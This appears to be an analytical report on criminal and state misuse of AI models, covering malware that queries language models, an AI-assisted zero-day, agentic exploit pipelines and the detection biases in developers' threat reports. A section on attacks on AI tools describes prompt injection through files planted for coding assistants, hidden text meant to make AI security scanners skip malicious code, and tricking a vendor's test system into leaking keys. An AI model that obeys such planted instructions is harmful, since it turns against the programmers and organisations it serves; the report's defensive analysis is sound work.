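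Google Threat Intelligence Group described two such actors in November 2025. A group with suspected links to China used Gemini to help attack unfamiliar types of system, including cloud infrastructure. Google counted this as a productivity gain, although it may have let the group reach victims it couldn't have reached before. The Iranian state hackers known as MuddyWater moved from publicly available tools to their own malware, which Google called an evolution in the group's capability. They also revealed their server's address and encryption key to Google when they asked Gemini for help with a script that contained both.

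### Malware that calls a language model

The same Google report described a technique with a stronger claim to novelty. Malware normally contains its instructions, but Google had found programs that requested some of theirs from a language model while running. Google has since described more such programs.

| Malware | What it gets from a model | Status when Google described it |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents | Used against Ukraine |
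| QUIETVAULT | Help searching for passwords and other secrets | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | New code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts for stealing and encrypting files | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs more malware | Probably experimental |
| PROMPTSPY | Directions for tapping and swiping on a phone | Unclear, with no copies found on Google Play |

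PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a Russian state hacking group, disguised it as an image generator. While the victim used it to make pictures, the program sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran the commands that came back.

Those commands collected information about the computer and copied its documents. Although the method was new, a programmer could have written the commands in advance in a few lines, and spyware was stealing documents long before language models existed. Leaving the commands out of the file might help the malware get past security software that looks for them. But the malware also depended on an outside service and on access tokens that were probably stolen, so it could stop working if someone cancelled the tokens.

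PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious but much less complete. Its developer wanted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid antivirus software, and one version was meant to be rewritten every hour. In the samples Google examined, however, the developer had switched off the rewriting function, and the program couldn't yet compromise a computer. GTG-20006 later pursued the same goal by having AI agents rebuild its malware between attacks, so the malware itself didn't need to contact a model.

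Google's November 2025 summary said attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Sandra Joyce, a Google vice-president, was more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. Her wording fits the evidence better, though PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had clearly got beyond the experimental stage.

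The change from OpenAI's verdict in October to Google's in November was also less sudden than it looks. Google had identified both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June, and OpenAI's verdict covered only its own models, not malware that used Gemini or Qwen.

Google's assessments did not become steadily more alarming. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still had not seen state hackers or influence operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities". The group's report that month described new malware, HONESTCUE, that was probably the work of one person or a small group with modest skills.

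PROMPTSPY, an Android program discovered by the security company ESET, makes better use of a model. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the position of the next tap or swipe. Malware with fixed instructions would need each button's position in advance, whereas a model can work with a screen the developer never saw. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that the operator could give the program a new goal without rewriting it. But one of its most inventive features needs no AI. If the victim tries to remove it, PROMPTSPY puts an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing it does nothing.

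### The zero-day that Google traced to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's maker knows about it. The maker therefore has no update to offer, and even careful users are exposed.

Several well-known criminal actors were planning to use the exploit against many victims at once. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication on a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit would have been most useful to criminals who already had a supply of stolen ones.

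Google told the program's maker about the flaw and concluded that its discovery "may have prevented" the mass attack. Google didn't say how close the criminals were to starting or how many of the program's users they could have reached, so this may have been a serious near-miss or a plan that would have achieved little.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit. The evidence it published came from the script:

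- The code contained a large number of explanatory comments, like those in a tutorial.
- One comment gave the flaw a severity score that Google considered a hallucination, meaning that a model had made it up.
- The script had detailed help menus and a tidy, textbook style common in the material that models learn from.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the script. Criminals have little reason to write a tutorial for an attack they want to keep secret. The invented severity score is especially strong evidence, because an official score would normally come after someone reported the flaw, and nobody had. Some careful programmers do write like this, but probably few of them would also make up a score.

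The script is much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have discovered or bought it, then asked a model to write the code. That would be ordinary in 2026. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, assumes that every threat actor uses AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI found the flaw before seeing the script. If AI did find it, the script would look AI-written 95 percent of the time. If a person found it, the script would still look AI-written 60 percent of the time, because so many criminals use AI for programming. Seeing the script should then raise the analyst's estimate only from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

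The type of flaw gave Google another reason to think AI had found it. The program's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. Conventional scanning tools mainly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they can miss a mistake in code that runs exactly as written. A language model can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended. This makes it more plausible that AI found the flaw, but a human expert reading the code could have noticed the same contradiction.

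Records of the criminals' conversations with the model could settle the question. Google didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini, so another company may have those records. If the criminals ran an open-weight model themselves, nobody may have them. Google may also have unpublished evidence. Based on the public evidence, AI almost certainly helped write the exploit and quite possibly found the flaw.

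Hultquist thinks there are "probably many more" AI-developed zero-days for each one Google can trace, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). He may well be right, since an attacker could remove the comments from a script in seconds, but this is an expert's expectation rather than a count.

### GTG-10007's search for flaws

Anthropic could see much more clearly how GTG-10007, the espionage group in Changsha, looked for zero-days, because the group used Claude to do it. One of its two undergraduate members was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company.

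The group built what Anthropic calls an "exploit foundry". AI agents reverse-engineered network equipment software, picked out possible vulnerabilities and wrote code to test them. They ran the code against copies of the product in a lab and revised it until something worked. The agents also recorded their findings and could keep working while the operators were away. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

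By comparison, Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). That is between seven and eight a month for all the attackers Google knew about, so a small group that included two students seems to have outdone all of them combined.

It almost certainly had not, because the two figures count different things. Google Threat Intelligence Group includes a flaw in its annual total only if someone used it maliciously before a public fix was available. GTG-10007's flaws were possible flaws found in a lab. If one in four were real and usable, the month's work would have produced about three. Google's discovery in May might not qualify for its annual count either, if the company did stop the criminals in time.

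Some of the group's research had firmer results. Its agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product that companies install to detect intruders, and the group confirmed them in its lab. It also developed working exploits for several families of network equipment and tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organisations around the world. The group did break into some organisations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it used any of the new flaws to do so. It had other ways in, including weak and stolen passwords.

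GTG-10007 is stronger evidence than the May case that AI can find new flaws for attackers, because Anthropic could watch the search as it happened. The May case is stronger evidence that criminals intended to use such a flaw on a large scale.

If zero-days became easy to obtain, that could also change who is at risk. Attackers have good reason to save a zero-day for a valuable target, since each use gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw. A group that expects to find several more next month has less reason to hold one back, and could use it on a school or a small business.

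Google's figures suggest the supply of zero-day exploits may be growing. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that attackers used 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) says AI has measurably changed the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. The increase is too large to dismiss easily, but August was only one month, and the total doesn't show how many of the 22 flaws AI had found.

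### New flaws and new techniques

The report that contains Anthropic's statement about familiar techniques also covers GTG-10007's zero-days and GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who got into WordPress sites through an undocumented flaw. The heading for the WordPress attack includes the words "novel exploitation".

These claims are compatible because attackers can use a known technique to exploit a newly discovered flaw, even one that exposes many systems. The WordPress flaw was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. Nobody had documented this one before, but programmers have known about race conditions for decades.

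Some attackers use old flaws to look for new ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw threat actors experimenting with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 vulnerabilities reported in China between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to help the model recognise similar flaws in other software. If it works, attackers will find many new flaws of familiar types.

Anthropic also wrote that no operation "depended" on a new technique, which does not rule out attackers using new methods alongside old ones. The hacktivist used the WordPress exploit in only some of the break-ins and could probably have carried out much of the campaign without it.

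The statement is therefore consistent with the cases, but inventing an entirely new technique is a very high standard that few human experts ever meet. An AI system could be extremely useful to attackers without meeting it. Whether a technique is new also matters little to the owner of a WordPress site with an undocumented flaw.

Sorting attacks into known categories can also make them look more familiar than they are. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts matched users' actions to a database of known techniques. If an attacker had done something new, the researchers would have had to put it in the nearest existing category or leave it out.

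### Attacks on AI tools

The techniques most likely to be new to the world are attacks on AI systems themselves, which were impossible until companies began to rely on these systems.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes malware from a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group planted files in the folders that AI coding assistants use, so that an assistant might run the attackers' scripts while helping a programmer. It also hid text in its code that was meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the dangerous part. In a related case, GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys.

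These attacks rely on prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material that an AI system will read. The technique is much newer than phishing or password theft, but security researchers were warning about it well before these cases, so the cases don't contradict Anthropic's statement. The attacks also resemble the old trick of hiding commands in a document that a trusted program will open.

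QUIETVAULT steals login tokens and also uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Using the victim's tools means the attacker doesn't have to pay for a model or risk being banned from one.

Such cases show that the spread of AI gives attackers new opportunities, but most provide little evidence of how much a chatbot helps someone plan or carry out an attack. TeamPCP's hidden instructions, for example, were short texts that a person could have written. Banning the group from every commercial model would not have protected the coding assistants it targeted.

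### Old techniques at a new speed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. The attacker then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for its agents. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of login credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator.

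Google called this a "critical evolution" in attackers' methods, but collecting exposed passwords on a large scale doesn't require a language model. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with an existing scanning tool. In Google's case, AI changed how quickly one attacker could go from an idea to a working operation.

APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, made a similar gain with known vulnerabilities. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that managing such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. Defenders would have known about each flaw, but a group with hundreds of tested exploits is more likely to have one that works against a particular victim.

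AI also makes malware easier to disguise. Attackers with suspected links to Russia padded two malicious programs with harmless code that a model had generated. One program checked 32 times whether the computer was set to daylight saving time. Padding is an old trick, and it partly failed in the other program because the model had added comments marking certain blocks of code as unused.

Influence operations have changed even less. Google's September report found that AI had improved translation, writing and the creation of fake personas, but had not produced a major advance. Mitchell reports that Google hadn't seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live campaign. That same month, Anthropic described something close to this when it exposed the network that copied an Iranian activist's style and talked to his contacts. Both accounts can be right because Google's covers only what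 its own investigators saw.

By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was writing that AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". One example in its report was exploit_agent, the Russian-speaking hackers' fully automated system. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

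Human attackers have long studied updates in this way, and the flaws are no longer zero-days by the time the system finds them. Google acknowledged that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new challenge came from speed and scale. Many AI-written exploits also fail, and Markovic notes that defenders now have to sort through large numbers of exploits that supposedly work but don't.

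Even so, speed alone can greatly increase the danger. Suppose a company installs security updates a week after they come out. If attackers need five days to develop an exploit, the company is exposed for two days. If an AI system can develop the same exploit in an hour, the company is exposed for almost the whole week, more than three times as long.

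## Detection bias: which attempts are seen and which are missed

Groups that run noisy automated systems such as exploit_agent are fairly easy to find. A quieter group could do as much damage and never appear in a report. Detection bias occurs when the way attempts get noticed makes the attempts people see differ from all the attempts attackers make. It can make attackers look more or less dangerous than they are.

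### How an operation gets into a report

Before a developer can publish a case, the attackers have to use a model that the company monitors. Its systems or staff then have to flag the activity, investigators have to look into it, and the company has to choose the case for a report. The chance of publication is the product of the four probabilities:

P(published) = P(monitored model) × P(flagged) × P(investigated) × P(chosen)

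Each probability after the first applies only to operations that reached that step. If any probability is zero, the result is zero. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers therefore can't enter the record this way, however much harm it does.

Very few cases get through all four steps. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and the one threat report it published in those months contained four case studies. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with organised operations, but the gap still leaves a lot of room to choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's threat intelligence team describes sharing what it learns with governments, partners and the public "when relevant".

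### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, careless attackers run 800 operations in a year and careful attackers run 200. Ninety percent of the careless operations use a monitored model, and developers flag and investigate half of those. Only 40 percent of the careful operations use a monitored model, because the rest use open-weight models or no AI. Developers flag and investigate just 10 percent of the careful operations that do use one.

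| Stage | Careless | Careful | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Use a monitored model | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Caught | 360 | 8 | 2% |
| Published | about 7 | 2 | 22% |

Careful attackers run a fifth of the operations but only 2 percent of the ones that developers catch.

This also distorts the observed success rate. Suppose 2 percent of careless operations and 30 percent of careful ones succeed, and that bans come too late to change the outcome. Then 16 careless and 60 careful operations succeed, or 7.6 percent of all operations. Among the 368 that developers catch, the expected success rate is only 2.6 percent. A developer that judged attackers only by the operations it caught would underestimate their success rate by about two-thirds, because it would miss around 58 of the 60 successful careful operations.

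The last row of the table assumes that developers publish 2 percent of the careless cases and 25 percent of the careful ones, which make better reading and teach defenders more. The careful share of published cases then returns to 22 percent, close to the true 20 percent, but only because the preference for interesting cases happens to offset the difficulty of catching careful operations. A careless operation has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.9 percent, chance of publication, and a careful one has a 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 percent, chance. If developers published half of the careful cases, the share would be 36 percent, and if they published a tenth, it would be 10 percent.

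Readers can't infer the true share of careful attackers from the published cases either. If only 50 of the 1,000 operations were careful, developers would catch about two of them, and if they published both, careful operations would make up 19 percent of the published cases. That is almost the same as the published share from a world with four times as many careful attackers.

Developers could help by publishing how many operations they flag, how many they investigate, and how many they leave out of their reports. They couldn't say what share of attackers never use a monitored model, because they have no way to count those attackers.

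### The direction of each bias

| What distorts the record | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Careless attackers are easier to catch | Attackers look less skilled |
| Developers publish notable cases | Attackers look more capable and inventive |
| Bans cut operations short | Attacks look less harmful |
| Investigators overlook ambiguous requests | Everyday help from AI looks rarer |
| Detection improves | Misuse seems to grow faster |

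Detection can depend on one person's carelessness. OpenAI might never have heard of the programme behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi if the user who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports had written them alone or used an open-weight model.

Skilled attackers can also be hard to pick out when they do use a monitored model. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk actors in their study of banned accounts often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used. Their data also contain relatively few examples of some methods that are common in real attacks, such as exploiting the directory systems that companies use to manage employees' accounts. The data don't show whether attackers use other tools for this work or use Claude without Anthropic noticing.

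A related bias makes attackers look more dependent on AI than they are. An operation that sends a model thousands of requests gives investigators far more to find than one that asks for help with a single script. Intruders who used AI for only 5 percent of their work would be underrepresented among detected cases even if they were no more careful than anyone else.

The preference for notable cases particularly affects claims about autonomy. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that in most of the operations it described, AI had carried out attacks directly or coordinated them. The company had picked those operations for being notable and novel, so the finding doesn't show that most attackers who use Claude let it run their attacks.

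### How early bans limit measured harm

Suppose an extortionist would steal $50,000 a week for ten weeks if nobody intervened. If the developer banned the extortionist after two weeks, the case study would show $100,000 in losses instead of $500,000. If the developer took six weeks to notice, the same attacker using the same model would cause $300,000 in losses. Measured harm therefore depends on how quickly the developer acted as well as on how dangerous the attacker was.

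Banks have had the same problem with phishing. Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, explain that British banks counted only actual losses, so their statistics excluded fraudulent transfers that they noticed in time to reverse. Insiders told them that the fraud figures would double if the banks were worse at recovering money, and argued for measuring "funds at risk" instead, the amount criminals could take if the banks' controls failed.

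AI developers could report something similar, such as how many organisations an attacker had working access to at the time of the ban. Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts partly does this because it counts potential as well as actual impact. But potential harm is easier to exaggerate than money already lost, because some of the intruders would have failed, lost interest or met a better-defended victim.

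Bans can also hide harm that they don't prevent. If the extortionist moves to another company's model after two weeks, victims still lose the other $400,000, but the first developer can't see it. A low figure in a case study could mean that the ban worked or that the attacker switched to another model.

Detection also favors slow attacks over fast ones. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each week of noticing any given operation. It will catch a six-month campaign 74 percent of the time and a one-week campaign only 5 percent of the time. The record will therefore overrepresent long campaigns, unless short ones are much easier to notice. As AI makes attacks faster, more of them could finish before anyone looks.

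### Ambiguous requests

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into the gray zone. A fraudster who asks for a translation leaves much weaker evidence than one who asks for a virus. The record probably undercounts translation, editing and routine programming, which case studies of fraud suggest are the most common kinds of help.

OpenAI has seen threat actors divide their work between several models, which makes misuse harder to detect. If a group uses one company's model to write its messages, another's to fix its code and a third's to sort its stolen data, each company might see only what looks like ordinary office work.

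Ambiguity may also distort one of OpenAI's more reassuring figures, its October 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam makes their purpose obvious, while a scammer usually has a reason to hide theirs. If OpenAI recognised nearly all of the first kind of use but only half of the second, a measured ratio of three to one would mean a true ratio of about 1.5 to one. OpenAI may have allowed for this, but it did not explain how it made the estimate.

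Investigators can also mistake innocent users for malicious ones. Security researchers write attack code for legitimate reasons, and novelists ask about crimes. Stricter rules would catch more of the ambiguous cases but also more innocent users, and any who didn't appeal would remain in the count of banned accounts.

### Better detection can look like growth

Anthropic banned more than sixteen times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. The number of people trying to misuse Claude may well have risen, but these figures don't show that it rose sixteenfold. Claude also gained users over the period, and Anthropic may have changed its rules, its tools or its spending on enforcement.

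In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for insurers, who need to know whether AI is becoming safer. They point out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that a count of bans mixes actual harm with harm the company prevented. They also had to remove one set of OpenAI's figures from 2024. OpenAI had withdrawn a feature that let people find shared ChatGPT conversations, and the automatic removal of those links made up more than 80 percent of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Counting those actions as incidents would have made a policy change look like a large increase in abuse.

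Trout and colleagues compared several measures of AI incidents with several measures of use. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. The trend reversed when they excluded lawsuits and publicly reported incidents and used only OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. Missing data from 2023 explain part of the reversal, so it isn't good evidence that AI became more dangerous, but it shows how much a trend can depend on whether the figures come from companies' own enforcement.

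The study of 832 banned accounts, in which the share of higher-risk users rose, could have a similar problem in future editions. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has already used their results to update its classifiers and look for the behaviour they associated with high risk. The next sample should therefore contain more high-risk accounts even if attackers change nothing. To separate changes in detection from changes in attackers' behaviour, Anthropic could run its old detection system alongside the new one for a while and compare what each catches.

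### What it means to find no major successes

Developers often report finding no sign of a serious type of misuse. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that the hacking cases in its report involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. How reassuring this is depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice any such activity.

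Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that five criminal groups misused these models and a 50 percent chance that none did, then learns that Anthropic found no such groups. If Anthropic catches half of such groups, it would miss all five only 3 percent of the time, so this person should lower the estimated chance that five groups misused the models to about 3 percent. If Anthropic catches only a tenth of them, it would miss all five 59 percent of the time, and the estimate should fall only to 37 percent.

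Anthropic says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and few people had access to the model at first. Criminals may therefore have been unable to misuse it rather than uninterested. At least one group, GTG-50020, showed interest by searching for an unreleased Claude model.

Finding no major successes is better evidence against a large number of them than against a small one. In the worked example, developers have only a 4 percent chance of catching a careful operation. If ten careful operations each achieved a major success, developers would miss all ten about two-thirds of the time, but if a hundred did, they would miss them all only about 2 percent of the time.

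Success can also change the chance of detection. When ransomware shuts down a hospital, the hospital knows at once, police investigate, and they may ask AI companies for records. But spies who copy a ministry's email try to keep the ministry from finding out. A developer that has seen no major successes therefore has more reason to be confident about destructive attacks than about espionage. Investigators may not trace even a well-publicised theft to a model, because the victim can know that data were stolen but not how the thieves wrote their code.

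### The lesson of commercial threat reports

Cybersecurity companies published case studies of attackers long before AI developers did. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 to see which threats got attention. Security companies published 629 of them, and independent research centres published the other 71.

They argued that security companies use public reports mainly as marketing for paid services. A company therefore has reason to publish cases with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Attacks on activists, journalists and charities rarely make good marketing, because these groups can't afford the services and attackers can often reach them with cheap, familiar methods.

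The data fit this argument. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed threats to civil society, and just 22 made them the main subject. For example, the security company SecureWorks found that 36 percent of the targets in one phishing campaign by the Russian hacking group APT28 belonged to civil society, second only to military targets at 41 percent. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. A reader of those reports would think the group was only occasionally interested in journalists and activists.

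The commercial reports were also selective about attackers. When they named a government behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 88 percent of cases. Independent researchers found more operations by other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, than by those three. Independent centres have their own bias towards civil society, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, so their reports can reveal that the commercial ones left out real threats but not the true proportions.

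AI developers sell models rather than protection, so their incentives differ somewhat from those of security companies. They want to show that they catch misuse, but a case in which their model did great harm could bring lawsuits or new laws. A dramatic case can also advertise how capable the model is. Anthropic's preference for notable and novel cases matches the security companies' preference for unusual techniques, but it also has an innocent explanation, because defenders learn little from repeated reports of the same phishing email.

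In other respects, the developers' record looks broader than the one Maschmeyer and colleagues studied. OpenAI has written at length about the harassment of Chinese dissidents. Anthropic has published cases linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, a Kenyan marketing business and a French advertising firm. This may be because a developer can see an operation without having the victim as a customer, whereas a security company mostly watches the networks of its paying clients. However, a developer misses attackers who use another company's model.

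### Foiled terrorist plots

Terrorism researchers have had the opposite problem from AI developers. For decades, most counted attacks that took place and left out plots the authorities stopped. Petter Nesser, who studies jihadist groups in Europe, explains in the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots the untapped data resource* that these counts can misrepresent the size and nature of the threat. About half of plots in Europe and three-quarters of those in the United States never become attacks.

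In 2018, jihadist attacks in Europe fell by about 50 percent from their high levels in the previous two years, and many people took this as a sign that the threat was disappearing. But when Nesser added the foiled plots, the total was still higher than in any year before 2015.

Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way. British authorities foiled 74 percent of plots and French authorities 41 percent. If each country had 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59, and someone who counted only attacks would think France faced more than twice the threat. For AI developers, the error is reversed. If two companies each had 100 malicious users and one caught 74 while the other caught 41, someone who counted only the users caught would think the company with better detection had the bigger problem.

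Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the capability of each country's security services did not solve the problem. Dividing a developer's case count by an estimate of its detection effort could easily fail to correct for detection bias too, because the effort probably finds some kinds of attacker much better than others.

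Research on terrorist plots also offers unusually direct evidence that the people who escape notice differ from those who get caught. A 2016 study by Nesser's institute found that European authorities failed to detect 57 percent of terrorists acting alone, but only 26 percent of groups. START found a similar pattern in the United States. True "lone wolves" were behind only 14 percent of plots. However, 63 percent of confirmed or possible lone wolves had some success, compared with about 21 percent of all plots. Most of the foiled plots involved government surveillance or informants, and informants cannot learn about a plan from someone who tells nobody.

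AI could change detection, because a criminal who uses AI agents instead of recruiting accomplices has fewer people who might talk to the police. If the model is monitored, the criminal gives the developer a detailed account of the plan and may be easier to catch than before. With an open-weight model, there may be no accomplice or developer to notice anything. Published cases would include almost no lone attackers of this kind, and terrorism research suggests that they could have a high success rate.

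One weakness of foiled plots as evidence is that the people who claim to have stopped them often benefit from the claim. Dahl notes in *The Plots that Failed* (2011) that organisations that study terrorism prosecutions have accused the US government of exaggerating how many plots it had foiled. Nesser guards against exaggeration by checking the evidence for the perpetrator, the target and the preparations. He leaves out a plot if all three are uncertain and puts it in a weaker category if only two are well documented.

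The same rule would work well for AI misuse. GTG-5004, the ransomware seller, would go in the weaker category because Anthropic had good evidence about the seller and the program but named no victims. An analyst could then check whether a conclusion still held without the weaker cases.

### Estimating the total from overlapping detections

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the tags. If many fish in the second batch are tagged, the first batch must have covered much of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula for the estimate. If the two batches contain n₁ and n₂ fish and m fish appear in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

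In principle, two AI companies could do the same with the operations they detect. If one found 200 operations, the other found 150, and 30 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000 operations. Together, the companies would have seen 320, leaving 680 unseen. Weaver and Collins tried this with phishing in *Fishing for phishes* (2007), using two major lists of reported phishing sites.

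The public record contains far too little overlap for a useful estimate of the total number of operations. The clearest match is the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI and Anthropic caught separately. If two companies had each published 40 cases with one in common, the estimate would be 1,600 operations, but a second match would cut it to 800. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* reports the same difficulty with lists of HIV patients, which overlapped too little to measure the missing population accurately.

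More data would not be enough, because the method also depends on several conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, lists six, and AI misuse would probably violate all of them.

| Condition | How it would fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every case is real | Companies ban some innocent users | Too high |
| All cases are equally easy to catch | Careful attackers evade every company | Too low |
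| The population doesn't change | Groups form, split up and quit | Usually too high |
| Both lists cover the same time and place | Companies investigate in different months | Too high |
| Researchers match cases correctly | Companies give one group different names | Too high |
| The lists are independent | Companies send each other tips | Too low |

In the worked example, unequal detection makes the estimate too low. Suppose the 720 careless and 80 careful groups that use monitored models all use models from the same two companies, and each company catches half of the careless groups and a tenth of the careful ones. Each company would find 368 operations, and about 181 would appear on both lists. The formula gives roughly 750, but the true number using monitored models is 800, and most of the missing 50 are careful. The estimate also leaves out the 200 operations that use no monitored model,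 which no comparison of the companies' lists could reveal.

Matching errors have the opposite effect. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread one and create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ghosts add to the count but not to the overlap, so the population looks too large. Anthropic numbers groups and OpenAI gives them joke names, which could easily produce ghosts, especially since one company may see a group's propaganda accounts and the other only its programmers.

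Attackers' choice of model can distort the estimate in either direction. If most groups stick to one company's model, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be far too high. If banned groups move to a competitor that also catches them, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate will be too low.

### Tips between companies

Sharing information helps developers defend against misuse, but it makes the estimate less reliable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers may also get leads from the same intelligence partners and public sources.

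*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares this with netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch. In the example with lists of 200 and 150, suppose the first company tells the second about 30 operations that it would otherwise have missed. The second list grows to 180 and the overlap to 60, so the estimate falls from 1,000 to 600 even though nothing about the attackers has changed.

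Statisticians can try to correct for such links, but they have to decide which links exist. Jones and colleagues showed how much this decision matters, using records of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. Three lists, covering drug treatment, arrests and probation, contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible, but their evidence came from surveys and deaths rather than from the lists.

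Estimates of modern slavery have caused a similar dispute. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, revisited the estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims that he had made for the British government from six overlapping lists. He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, described a long-standing controversy over the method's assumptions and tested the method on subsets of data for which they knew the answer. AI companies have fewer lists than these researchers, and no independent survey of attackers that could rule out an absurd total.

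Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, estimated the number of plots under way at any time by multiplying the number that began each year by their average length, a method that does not use overlapping lists. Thirty plots began over 9.8 years, or about 3.1 a year, and the average plot lasted about 270 days, or 0.74 years, so about 2.3 were under way at any time. Adding five plots with unknown starting dates raised this to 2.6, which Kaplan rounded to three.

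The calculation works for terrorism because it covers only plots that end in an arrest or an attempted attack, and both usually become public. An operation that misuses AI can succeed and never become public, so the same calculation would count only those that developers eventually catch.

Comparing lists can still be useful without an estimate of the total. Moore and Clayton studied companies that banks pay to remove phishing sites. Sites that imitated a company's clients lasted an average of 13 hours when the company knew about them and 112 hours when only a competitor did. Each company had appeared to remove sites very quickly because its records contained only the sites it had found.

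AI companies could run the same test by checking how long an operation continued on one company's service after another had banned it. Each company would need to record when it first noticed an operation and whether a tip had led to the discovery. Researchers could then exclude discoveries that came from tips when measuring what each company had missed, and the companies could keep sharing tips to stop attacks.

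## What outside evidence confirms, corrects and adds

Comparing developers' lists can reveal only operations that used a monitored model. Victims, security companies and government agencies start from a damaged network or a suspicious website, so they can find attacks that no developer noticed. However, they usually know less than developers do about what AI contributed.

### Misuse that developers see poorly

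According to OpenAI, the campaign against Takaichi was part of China's "cyber special operations" strategy, which emphasises Chinese open-weight models that teams run locally, where no developer can monitor their use. In June 2026 OpenAI called it ironic that two Chinese campaigns had used an American model to write about American AI, and said it could not tell why. This may partly be a selection effect, because teams that followed the strategy would never have appeared in OpenAI's records.

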